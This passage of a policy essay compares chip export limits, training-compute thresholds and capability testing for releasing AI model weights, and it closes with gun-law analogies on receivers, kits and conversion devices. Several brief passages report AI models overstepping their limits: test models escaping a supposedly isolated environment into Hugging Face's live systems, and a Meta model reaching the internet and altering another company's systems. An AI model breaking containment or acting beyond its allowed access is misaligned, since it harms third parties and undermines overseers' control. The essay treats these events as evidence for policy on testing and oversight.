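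Performance density is the score divided by the area of the chip's processor in square millimetres. The A100 measures 826, which gives a density of 6.04. A chip falls into the strictest category if it scores at least 4,800, or if it scores at least 1,600 and has a density of at least 5.92. The second condition is there because smaller chips can be combined in clusters. If a company cut the A100's design in half and sold the halves as separate chips, each would score only 2,496, but its density would still be 6.04, so it would need a licence. A quarter of an A100 would score 1,248, which is too low to meet either condition.

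The 2023 rule also created a lower category. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), it covers chips with a density below 5.92 that either score from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density of at least 1.6, or score at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, does 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a score of 2,368. Its processor measures about 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 2.9. The H20 falls outside the category because its score is 32 points too low for the first range and its density is about 0.3 too low for the second.

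The H20 has about 15 percent of the H100's processing score, but its memory is faster, at about 4 terabytes per second compared with 3.35. When a language model writes text, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory repeatedly, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. Nvidia had reduced the processing performance that the rule measured but kept the memory speed that customers needed for running models. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that it now needed a licence for the H20, and a few months later the government agreed to grant such licences.

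In December 2025 the administration went further and authorized sales of Nvidia's H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. That chip scores about 15,800, more than three times the strictest limit. Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue in *The LLM Mirage* that officials could reverse themselves so easily because they had never defined the weapons risk that the chip limits were meant to prevent, and that the debate therefore became a negotiation over business interests. Their argument is persuasive but incomplete, since a government that had defined the risk could still have accepted it in exchange for revenue.

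Sudden changes like these are hard on exporters, and companies had asked for more warning in 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment. A chip limit doesn't affect chips that have already left the country, so announcing one early makes it less effective.

### Lines based on training compute

Export officials count a chip's operations per second. For a model, regulators count all the operations that went into training it. A good estimate for most language models is

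training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the model's weights and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training text. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and then only these active parameters count.

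Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 100 billion × 20 trillion = 1.2 × 10^25 operations. That is over the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and well under the 10^26 threshold that American lawmakers and officials have preferred. The developer could stay below the European threshold by stopping at 16 trillion tokens, and would need about 167 trillion to reach the American one with a model of the same size.

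The threshold of 10^26 operations appeared in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers to report on models trained above it. In January 2025 the Commerce Department used the same threshold in ECCN 4E091, the entry for the weights of advanced closed models. Exporting such weights would require a licence, with a presumption of refusal for most destinations. The count of operations included fine-tuning but not collecting and curating training data.

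The Bureau of Industry and Security called training compute a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance. It wrote that research showed more compute goes with better performance "given a fixed model architecture". Developers also set a compute budget before training starts, so they can know in advance whether a model will need a licence. The bureau said it would consider better measures if they appeared.

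The bureau set the threshold at 10^26 operations partly because government experts agreed that models at that level would make threatening activities significantly easier. It also thought it would be futile to control models below that threshold, because companies already stored them around the world and foreign developers offered their own. The bureau exempted published weights, in line with the usual exclusion for published material, and also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one. Nobody was known to have published a model above 10^26, and the bureau judged that, for the time being, the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks. Outsiders could also fine-tune a published model without bringing it under control, as long as the extra training stayed below 2 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the original total, whichever was higher.

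The same rule dealt with the ageing problem for chips by scheduling increases in advance. Approved data-centre companies in most countries could install chips with a combined score of 633 million per country in early 2025, rising in steps to 5.064 billion in 2027. At about 15,800 per H100, this allowed roughly 40,000 chips at the start and 320,000 at the end. The bureau meant these allowances to stay about a year behind the clusters that the most advanced models would need. Companies could plan around a published schedule, and officials did not have to wait for a lobbying campaign to raise the figure. But the schedule rested on a forecast that was never tested, because the department announced on 13 May 2025, two days before most duties under the rule were to begin, that it would rescind the rule. Gupta and Reddie observe that the department cited burdens on industry and harm to diplomatic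 relations, and did not discuss the risks that the rule was supposed to reduce.

The European threshold does affect open-weight models. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Providers of free and open-source models normally don't have to supply the technical documentation the Act requires, but they lose this exemption if their model poses systemic risk. The developer in the example could still publish its weights, but it would have all these duties.

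The Act allows for the presumption being wrong in either direction. A provider can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below it. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law from the European Parliament.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and counts the developer's later fine-tuning towards the total. Developers must publish information about a new model when they release it and report serious safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. From 2027, a state agency must advise the legislature every year on whether the definitions need updating.

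New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses the same two figures and takes effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier version would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed that ban. Neither state bars a developer from publishing weights based on how much compute it used.

### How well compute tracks danger

A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated in two ways. As chips get cheaper, more developers cross it. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in early 2023, was probably the first model trained with more than 10^25 operations, and by mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30. Developers also find better training methods, so a model below the threshold can do what once required a model above it.

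These changes require opposite corrections. Export officials responded to cheaper computers by raising the limit, and a regulator who wanted to cover only a few leading developers would do the same with training compute. But a regulator who wanted the threshold to mark a constant level of danger would have to lower it. Epoch AI researchers estimated that, between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, after two years a model trained with 1.25 × 10^25 operations could match one trained with 10^26 at the start. The Commerce Department's reasoning held only for "a fixed model architecture", but developers keep changing their architectures.

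DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in December 2024, was an early sign of how much a developer could do below both thresholds. The model has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out at about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold. The company used H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rule. Gupta and Reddie cite DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built from V3, as evidence that limits on hardware do not reliably limit what developers can make with it.

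Distillation weakens the measure further. A developer trains a small model to imitate a large model's answers. The small model picks up part of the large one's ability, but its compute total does not normally include the compute used to train the large one. DeepSeek, for example, published a series of much smaller models trained on the output of its R1 model. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed this gap by also covering models distilled from a covered model, if the distilled model cost more than $5 million to train. Enforcing such a clause against an outside developer would require evidence of whose answers that developer had used.

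Users can also get better results from a model by using more computation when they run it. They can let it reason at length before it answers, or have it attempt a problem a hundred times and keep the best result. Producing one token takes about two operations per active parameter, so the model in the example would need about 2 × 10^17 operations to write a million tokens of reasoning. That is a tiny fraction of the 1.2 × 10^25 used in training, but it may determine whether the model solves a hard problem. The training total does not include this computation. Unlike the company behind a closed model, the developer of an open-weight model cannot cap how much of it users run.

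Gupta and Reddie object more fundamentally that some of the most useful military AI is tiny. Ukraine's forces use models with only a few million parameters on small onboard computers, and there is a Chinese-origin dataset for training software to identify radar and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers. No plausible compute threshold would cover such systems. They therefore want governments to define weaponization by intended use and demonstrated ability, and to measure it with regularly updated tests.

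The small systems are a good reason not to treat compute as a measure of military risk in general. They matter less to a rule about general-purpose models, where the worry is that one download could help with many kinds of harm. Regulators can also set separate thresholds for particular dangers. Biden's executive order did this for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, which developers had to report if training used more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general threshold.

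Officials cannot check an open-weight model's training compute from its weights file alone. They can work out how many parameters are active, but the file does not record the other input to the compute formula, the number of training tokens. They have to trust the developer's figure or estimate it from the chips the developer had and how long it used them. A foreign company with no duty to report might disclose neither its token count nor its chip use.

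Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of these criticisms but argue that the alternatives are worse at identifying in advance which models need testing. Estimating compute takes a few minutes with figures that every large developer already has, whereas testing a model for dangerous abilities requires specialists and cannot begin until the model exists. A developer that knows months ahead that it will cross a threshold can arrange tests and tighten security before the weights exist. A small company or university far below the threshold can ignore the rule. Supporters of MTOPS made a similar argument, with some justification, since the government went years without finding a workable replacement.

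The case for a compute threshold is strongest when exceeding it leads only to closer examination. If the threshold is too low, some harmless models are tested unnecessarily, which costs money but is easy to correct. If it is too high or out of date, a dangerous model goes unexamined, and nobody can recall it once its weights are open. A regulator who uses compute as a first filter therefore has reason to set a low threshold and keep the power to examine models below it, which the European Commission has.

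Using the same number to decide which weights a developer may publish is much harder to justify. The developer in the example could bring its model below the European threshold by leaving out a fifth of the training text, but the model's position relative to the threshold would be almost no evidence of whether it could help someone break into a hospital's network.

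## Capability tests as the line for AI models

A government worried about attacks on hospital networks could test whether a model can carry one out, instead of measuring how much computation was used to train it. A rule based on such tests needs a capability threshold, a level of tested ability at which a law or a developer's policy requires different treatment. Like the machinegun definition, this rule depends on function. An examiner can settle most machinegun cases by firing the gun, but testers cannot observe everything a model can do. They have to choose a few tasks, and the results depend heavily on which ones they choose.

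### From a harm to a cut-off

Designing a capability test starts with naming a harm and the people who might cause it. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) complains that developers routinely leave the people vague, and proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A model that adds nothing to what a state intelligence service can do may greatly help a student with a few hundred dollars, so a test designed around one is little use for judging the risk from the other.

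Testers need a substitute task because they can't attack a real hospital or release a real pathogen. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) describe capability as an imperfect proxy for risk. Harm also depends on how many people want to cause it and how well their targets defend themselves. Some researchers would therefore set thresholds on risk itself, meaning likelihood and severity together. Raman and colleagues doubt that this would give a usable line, because risk estimates for rare catastrophes span a very broad range.

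Next, testers try to get the model's best performance, which they call elicitation. They give it tools, time and repeated attempts, and they switch off its safeguards. With an open-weight model, they have to assume that outsiders will do the same, and that some will train the model further to restore abilities the developer removed. Elicitation can be dangerous. In July 2026, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount, OpenAI ran several models with reduced safeguards in what it believed was an isolated test environment. The models found a previously unknown vulnerability and reached Hugging Face's live systems.

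A score also needs a baseline. Raman and colleagues want evaluators to separate "minimal" from "substantial" increases in risk by comparing a model with suitable base cases. An evaluator could choose an internet search, the best model that anyone can already download, or the best closed model with its safeguards on. The same new model might seem to add substantial risk compared with an internet search but none compared with the closed model.

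The last step is to choose the threshold. Raman and colleagues recommend a margin of safety to allow for errors in estimating and reducing risks. For instance, if officials could not accept a model that completes a certain attack half the time, they might set the threshold at one time in five, on the assumption that attackers will get more out of the model than testers did. Models with open weights need a wider margin because the developer can't tighten safeguards after release if someone builds better tools around the model.

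### Benchmarks, simulated attacks and trials with people

Benchmarks are sets of problems that testers can mark in the same way for every model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses 70 short hacking tasks to compare models over time. The tasks range from 18 that suit a technically minded beginner to eight that normally take an expert with at least ten years' experience, and each model gets five attempts at each task. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on these tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. Benchmarks are easy to repeat, but they measure skills one at a time, and with only eight expert tasks, solving one more raises a model's score at that level by 12.5 percentage points.

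A simulated operation tests whether a model can combine the skills. AISI's "The Last Ones" is a mock company network of about 20 machines, where an attacker must complete 32 steps in order. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier, so its lag was longer here than on the short tasks. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. AISI also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for that step or has lost track of a long plan. The network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, which makes the attack easier than most real ones.

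An uplift trial, unlike the other two methods, involves human participants, with volunteers standing in for the people who would misuse a model. Researchers randomly assign some volunteers to use a model and the internet, and the others to use only the internet. The uplift is the difference in success between the two groups. Active Site, a nonprofit, ran such a trial in the summer of 2025, with 153 novices attempting laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus. About 5 percent of those with models completed the core tasks, compared with about 7 percent of those without, a difference that chance could easily explain.

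Written tests from the same summer were much more worrying. Zhang reports that on questions about practical laboratory problems, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model, and the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. The trial suggests that a model that can answer like an expert doesn't turn a beginner into one, but so few volunteers finished that it could have detected only a very large effect, and most volunteers lacked an attacker's motivation or time. Trials also take months, and by December 2026 the models tested in this one are more than a year old.

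### The assessment of Kimi K3

In July 2026 two government bodies, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit), tested Kimi K3 on a benchmark and a simulated attack just before Moonshot published the model's weights. Moonshot had opened the model to users on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published their results on 23 July. The table combines the figures in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) with two from other sources. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives the American average on the benchmark, and The Decoder gives GLM-5.2's code-execution result.

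| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2, the best earlier open model | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% on average |
| Full code execution, out of 41 tasks | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It records how far the model gets with each one, from triggering the flaw to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. Kimi K3 never reached that last stage but scored 32 percent because the benchmark gives credit for earlier stages.

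Kimi K3's score of zero out of 41 is fairly strong evidence of a real limit. If the model succeeded on more than about 7 percent of such problems, it would score zero less than one time in twenty. However, all 41 flaws are in one piece of software, and a model might do better on other software.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to attack the simulated network. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models did so in six and seven. One success in ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent, so the average step reached is a better measure of how far Kimi K3 trailed the closed models. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if somebody directs it to and gives it initial access.

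The institutes called their findings on Kimi K3 preliminary. They ran only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. They also placed it on a chart of overall hacking ability, where a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, raising a 50 percent chance to about 91 percent. Kimi K3's position is less certain than those of the other models because it is based on ExploitBench alone.

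The testers had also switched off the system-level safeguards on the American models, which members of the public can't do. The comparison with those models therefore measures how far Moonshot's technology lags. GLM-5.2 is a better baseline for marginal risk because attackers could already download it. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 on both tests.

A cut-off at completing the simulated attack even once would have barred the release of Kimi K3, but a cut-off at full code execution would not have. The institutes set neither cut-off and had no power over Moonshot, a company in Beijing. Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed.

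### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable. Most large developers now publish safety policies that work as if-then commitments. If a model crosses a threshold, the company must add certain safeguards or hold the model back. Nearly all of these policies cover hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to Zhang. Companies revise them often, and Meta and Anthropic issued new versions in 2026. The 2025 versions from OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind apply quite differently to open release.

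OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has two capability levels, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. Fixing the year stops small increases from adding up unnoticed. OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before it releases a High model. Few safeguards still work once the weights are published, so a High model would be very hard to release openly under this rule. OpenAI judged that even a version of gpt-oss-120b it had fine-tuned for misuse stayed below High.

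Meta, which had published more capable weights than any other American company, tied its risk levels to release in its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025. If a model would significantly help someone carry out a catastrophic scenario, Meta would keep it in-house until it had reduced the risk. If the model would uniquely enable the scenario, Meta would stop developing it. One scenario was the fully automated takeover of a company network protected according to best practices. Kimi K3's single success would not meet that description, because nobody was defending the simulated network.

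Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 limits open release more indirectly. It recommends a standard of security against theft of the weights for each "critical capability level". Publishing the weights would defeat the purpose of that security, so reaching one of these levels would normally rule out open release, even though the framework does not ban it.

These policies are least clear about what happens when the tests are inconclusive. In February 2026 Anthropic admitted that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Zhang also cites David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. The developer of a closed model can respond to an unclear result with monitoring and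 tighter filters. A policy for open weights has to state in advance whether a model with an unclear result may be released.

### The June order and the August framework

The US government adopted its own capability threshold on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of hacking ability. A developer can ask whether a model under development qualifies, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using these provisions to require a licence or approval for releasing or publishing models. Because the tests cover only hacking, a model whose only dangerous abilities were in biology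 would not qualify.

Keeping the tests secret makes them harder to evade. Gun makers got around the 1994 feature list by reading it and redesigning their guns, but a developer can't train a model to do badly on tests it has never seen. The drawback is that a developer can't work out for itself which side of the line its model falls on and has to ask the government. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) add that secrecy gives officials some room to widen or narrow the review without notice or public consultation.

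On 4 August, White House staff showed companies the finished framework for these reviews but did not publish it, so outsiders know about it only from people who attended or heard about it from someone who did. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. Ramkumar (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that "state-of-the-art" refers to performance on cybersecurity and hacking benchmarks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably qualify, while SpaceX and Meta might not.

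Companies are supposed to submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch, and officials from several parts of the administration will review it, according to Fortune (2026). Axios adds that only a limited number of employees could use the model during the review, and it would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs. Ramkumar's industry sources consider it risky to skip a voluntary review, especially if a safety problem came up afterwards, and they have some reason to think so because the June letter led Anthropic to withdraw two models.

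Attendees could not photograph or scan the final text, and a second Axios *Scoop* (2026), from September, found that companies were essentially relying on memory. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right wants the text published, and that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview. The White House had still not released the text as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

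### Should open weights be exempt?

The framework exempts US open-weight models and, Axios reports, explicitly states that nothing restricts open models once they are released. According to TechCentral.ie, the likely motive is competition with China, whose companies make many of the leading open models. A voluntary scheme has no power over those companies. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer told Axios, in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), that it was "never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", Alibaba's model family. A review that included open models would therefore slow only the American ones. Open models also help defenders, and The Decoder notes that Hugging Face used some to defend itself against OpenAI's runaway test.

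Hoefer is right about Kimi K3, but that doesn't explain why Meta should be exempt. MacCarthy notes that during a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through an outside vendor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no sense in testing it less rigorously just because anyone will be able to download it.

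Testers can remove an open model's safeguards before measuring its capabilities, so the test covers what the public will soon have. This answers opponents of reviewing open models, who often argue that review would be pointless because users can strip out any safeguards within minutes. It is a better reply than MacCarthy's, which is that closed models have the same weakness and that it is no reason to leave safeguards out. Although easy removal makes safeguards less valuable, it makes the test more valuable, because the developer gets only one chance to act on the result.

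Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, complained that a voluntary review framework covering only closed models "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of firms. A company could avoid review by publishing its model's weights, though few would give away a leading model for that reason.

For now the exemption probably changes little, because most American open models wouldn't meet the "state-of-the-art" condition. It will start to matter when one of them catches up. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies at the August meeting they were considering extending the review to open models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, adds that exempt models might face review after a breakthrough in capability. But if officials learn of the breakthrough from a published model, the review will come too late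 to affect the release. An extension would have to apply before release to any model that its developer expects to reach the threshold.

### Effort, moving lines and self-grading

Every capability score depends on how hard the testers tried. The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton argues in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) that testing a model in isolation significantly understates the risk, because attackers combine it with tools and with software that manages its work. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the attackers in the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 built such software around a commercial coding model, mostly from open-source tools. AISI acknowledges that it probably underestimated open models slightly because it did not tune its setup for them.

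Persistence also matters, because a model that succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt has a 1 − (1 − p)^n chance of succeeding at least once in n attempts. With a 10 percent success rate per attempt, that chance is 65 percent over ten attempts and 96 percent over thirty. AISI estimated that one full run on its simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model, so the cost would not stop many attackers from trying again. Alert defenders might stop them, which is one reason to include such defenders in simulated networks.

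A regulator can deal with much of this by specifying the test conditions. Just as Canada's limit on muzzle energy makes sense only for a given cartridge, a limit on hacking ability makes sense only for a given set of tools, number of attempts and computing budget. The regulator could, for example, give the model ten attempts with standard tools and set the cut-off low enough to account for attackers who get better results than the test. Critics could still dispute the conditions, but the rule would state them explicitly.

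"State of the art" is harder to fix because it compares a model with its rivals rather than with a fixed level of danger. Opus 4.6 was among the most capable closed models for hacking in February 2026. By June, GLM-5.2 could match it on AISI's short tasks, but that level was no longer near the top. A relative line would require review of Opus 4.6 but not GLM-5.2, although the two could do much the same damage. Export officials applied a similarly relative standard when they raised the MTOPS limit to keep up with the market.

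A relative line has a rationale in cybersecurity. AISI regards the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to fix weaknesses, using the best closed models, before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. Once defenders have fixed those weaknesses, an older model is less dangerous. The argument fails for hospitals that don't install the fixes, and it is weak in biology because nobody can patch the human body the way they patch software.

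The length of the lag also depends on the test. AISI measured a lag of four months on short tasks and about seven on its simulated network. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's index. K-News reported in *DeepSeek почти сравнялась с секретной моделью OpenAI в тестах на кибервзлом* (2026) that in November the testing company Vals found a DeepSeek model only slightly behind Daybreak, a hacking model that OpenAI offers to a restricted group. A developer allowed to choose among these tests could probably find one that puts its model on the side of the line it prefers.

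The main problem with letting developers test their own models is that a developer that wants to publish has an incentive to stop testing once the results look acceptable. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a model scored low because it lacks a capability or because the developer didn't test it thoroughly. They can repeat the tests after the weights are released, which may discourage outright lying, but the release can't be undone. Their tests may also miss problems. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in November that Chinese models can differ in behaviour and security in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect.

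Outside testing before release is feasible, and CAISI already does it. In May 2026 the government signed new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The release of Kimi K3 suggests how to do the same for open weights. Moonshot offered the model as a service more than a week before the date it had promised to publish the weights, and the two institutes needed only seven days to publish their first results. A rule could require a longer interval, so that outsiders can test a model while its developer can still decide not to publish the weights.

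## Parts, kits and conversion

Tests before release measure only the original model, but users can train it further or connect it to other software once they have the weights. Gun law faces a similar problem when companies sell loose parts, or kits that buyers finish at home. Congress, ATF and the courts have had to decide which part of a gun counts as the gun, and how close to working an object must be before the law treats it as a weapon.

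### The part that counts as the gun

From 1938 to 1968, federal law defined a firearm to include "any part or parts" of one. A 1968 House report, which ATF (2021) quoted in a proposed rule, called it "impractical to have controls over each small part of a firearm". The Gun Control Act of that year therefore treats one part, the frame or receiver, as a firearm in its own right. The frame or receiver is the structure that holds the parts that fire the gun.

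A company that makes bare receivers needs a licence and must put a serial number on each one. A dealer who sells one must run a background check. The Act requires none of this for a separate barrel, trigger, stock or magazine. Congress sensibly chose to regulate the frame or receiver. Every gun needs one and owners seldom replace it, so its serial number can identify the gun for decades.

Congress did not define the receiver, however. A 1968 regulation described it as the part that houses the hammer, the bolt or breechblock (which closes the rear of the barrel) and the firing mechanism. That description fitted the revolvers and simple shotguns most civilians then owned. In an AR-15, the lower half of the housing holds the hammer and firing mechanism, and the upper half holds the bolt. For decades, ATF had treated the lower half as the receiver because it came closest to the definition.

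People facing charges over lower receivers pointed out that the regulation did not describe those parts. In *United States v. Rowold* (2019), a federal judge in Ohio agreed that a receiver had to be a single unit holding all three components. Federal judges in California read the regulation the same way in *Jimenez* (2016) and *Roh* (2020). Many popular pistols, including Glocks, have no hammer, and ATF's *Definition of "Frame or Receiver" and Identification of Firearms* (2022) warned that, if other courts followed, as many as 90 percent of guns in the United States might have no regulated frame or receiver.

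In 2022, ATF redefined a firearm's frame or receiver as the single part that houses one specified component. The new rule also includes pictures of common models and keeps most earlier classifications, including that of the AR-15's lower receiver. Naming the familiar cases was wise because gun makers had relied on those classifications for years, even though the old definition did not support them.

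### Unfinished frames and kits

The same rule dealt with "ghost guns", which are guns without serial numbers that people make at home from kits or nearly finished frames. Sellers had argued that the kits and frames were not yet firearms, so buyers needed no background check. Police reported 1,758 suspected home-made guns to ATF in 2016 and 19,344 in 2021. The total for 2016 through 2021 was about 45,240, including 692 from homicides or attempted homicides. Some of the increase may reflect better reporting, and ATF thought the totals were still too low because police often mistook such guns for factory-made ones.

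Under the rule, a kit counts as a firearm if a buyer can "readily" turn it into a working gun, and an unfinished frame counts if a buyer can readily complete it. ATF lists eight factors for deciding this: time, ease, expertise, equipment, availability of parts, expense, scope (how much of the object has to change) and feasibility (whether the work would ruin the object). Raw material, such as a block of metal, does not count. Earlier rulings that particular unfinished frames were not firearms became invalid, so ATF had to evaluate those products again.

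A part's classification can depend on what is sold with it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF "Ghost Gun" Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), a seller who asks for a ruling must also submit any tools, templates, instructions and marketing material that it supplies. The same piece of plastic might therefore be a frame when sold with tools but not when sold alone.

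Manufacturers and hobbyists challenged the rule on its face, arguing that the Gun Control Act could never cover a kit or an unfinished frame. Seven Supreme Court justices rejected that argument in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). Justice Neil Gorsuch needed only one kit that the Act clearly covered, and he chose Polymer80's "Buy Build Shoot" kit. In an ATF test, someone who had never seen the kit before made a pistol from it in 21 minutes with common tools.

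Gorsuch took his standard from the Act, which expressly counts a starter gun as a weapon. Starter guns normally fire blanks, but courts had found that a person with no specialised knowledge could convert one to fire live rounds in less than an hour. He reasoned that Congress must have considered such a gun "readily" converted, and that the kit took no more effort. For unfinished frames he relied partly on ordinary speech, in which a writer may call an incomplete manuscript a novel. He accepted that a few lines are not a novel, and left the harder cases for later.

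Justice Clarence Thomas objected in dissent that Congress put "readily be converted" in the definition of a weapon but left it out of the clause on frames. This was probably the challengers' best argument on that part of the rule, but they weakened it by accepting ATF's earlier, decades-long practice of regulating some unfinished frames.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined the majority but worried that honest sellers might not know which products the rule covered. He was reassured because most of the relevant offences require proof that the seller knew the conduct was illegal. Justice Sonia Sotomayor was less concerned, since a seller who is unsure can ask ATF for a classification.

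A federal judge in Texas, Reed O'Connor, held in August 2026 that the eight factors do not make clear when a piece of metal or plastic becomes a firearm, according to TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026). He also held that the restrictions violate the Second Amendment. The Supreme Court had not settled either question, because it had ruled only on whether the Act authorised the rule. O'Connor's order protects one company, Defense Distributed, for certain products, and the members of one gun-rights group. ATF may replace the rule anyway. AmmoLand's *ATF Set to Introduce New Frames and Receivers Rule* (2026) reported in April that the bureau was preparing a new one.

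O'Connor's criticism applies much better to the eight factors than to the starter gun. ATF gave the factors no weights, as with the brace criteria, and set no limit on time or cost. With a starter gun, the seller has a known object for comparison, and anyone can measure how long the conversion takes.

### Devices that count as machineguns

Federal law is stricter about conversion to automatic fire. Its definition of a machinegun covers the weapon, its frame or receiver, and any part designed and intended "solely and exclusively" to convert a weapon into a machinegun. A pocket-sized conversion device is therefore legally a machinegun, even if its owner has no gun to put it in. The 1986 ban on private possession applies to any such device made since then.

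A single part counts as a machinegun only if it is designed and intended "solely and exclusively" for conversion, so a part that also has an ordinary use is not covered. Congress left those words out for combinations of parts. A combination counts if it is designed and intended for conversion, or if one person has all the parts needed to assemble a machinegun.

A rifle that such a device could convert is still classified as an ordinary rifle. The challengers in *VanDerStok* feared that if unfinished frames counted as frames, ATF might classify AR-15 receivers as machinegun receivers, because people can convert them. The government assured the Supreme Court that AR-15 receivers do not qualify, and Gorsuch wrote that nothing in his reasoning suggested otherwise. Congress had in effect restricted the device and not the popular rifle, which protects the public only as long as the devices are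 hard to get.

The definition of a machinegun includes a disabled weapon that someone can readily restore to automatic fire, so removing an ability does not change the category if the owner can easily put it back.

### "Specially designed" parts

Export officials deal with many more parts. A military truck has thousands, many of which are also used in delivery vans. The control lists name the most sensitive parts and cover many others with the phrase "specially designed", which the Commerce Department has defined with a two-step test since 2013.

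The first step catches an item if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for reaching a controlled level of performance. It also catches any part, accessory or software for use in or with a controlled item, which taken literally includes the truck's floor mats. The second step releases a part, accessory or piece of software that meets any one of six conditions:

- officials have formally determined that it does not need this control
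- it is a simple item such as a screw, washer, spring or wire
- it matches the function, performance, form and fit of a part in an uncontrolled product that has reached production
- its developer meant it for both controlled and uncontrolled products
- its developer meant it for general use, with no particular product in mind
- its developer meant it only for uncontrolled products

For this purpose, products controlled only under the anti-terrorism rules, which are the lightest, largely count as uncontrolled. A company that relies on any of the last three conditions needs documents from the time of development to prove what it intended.

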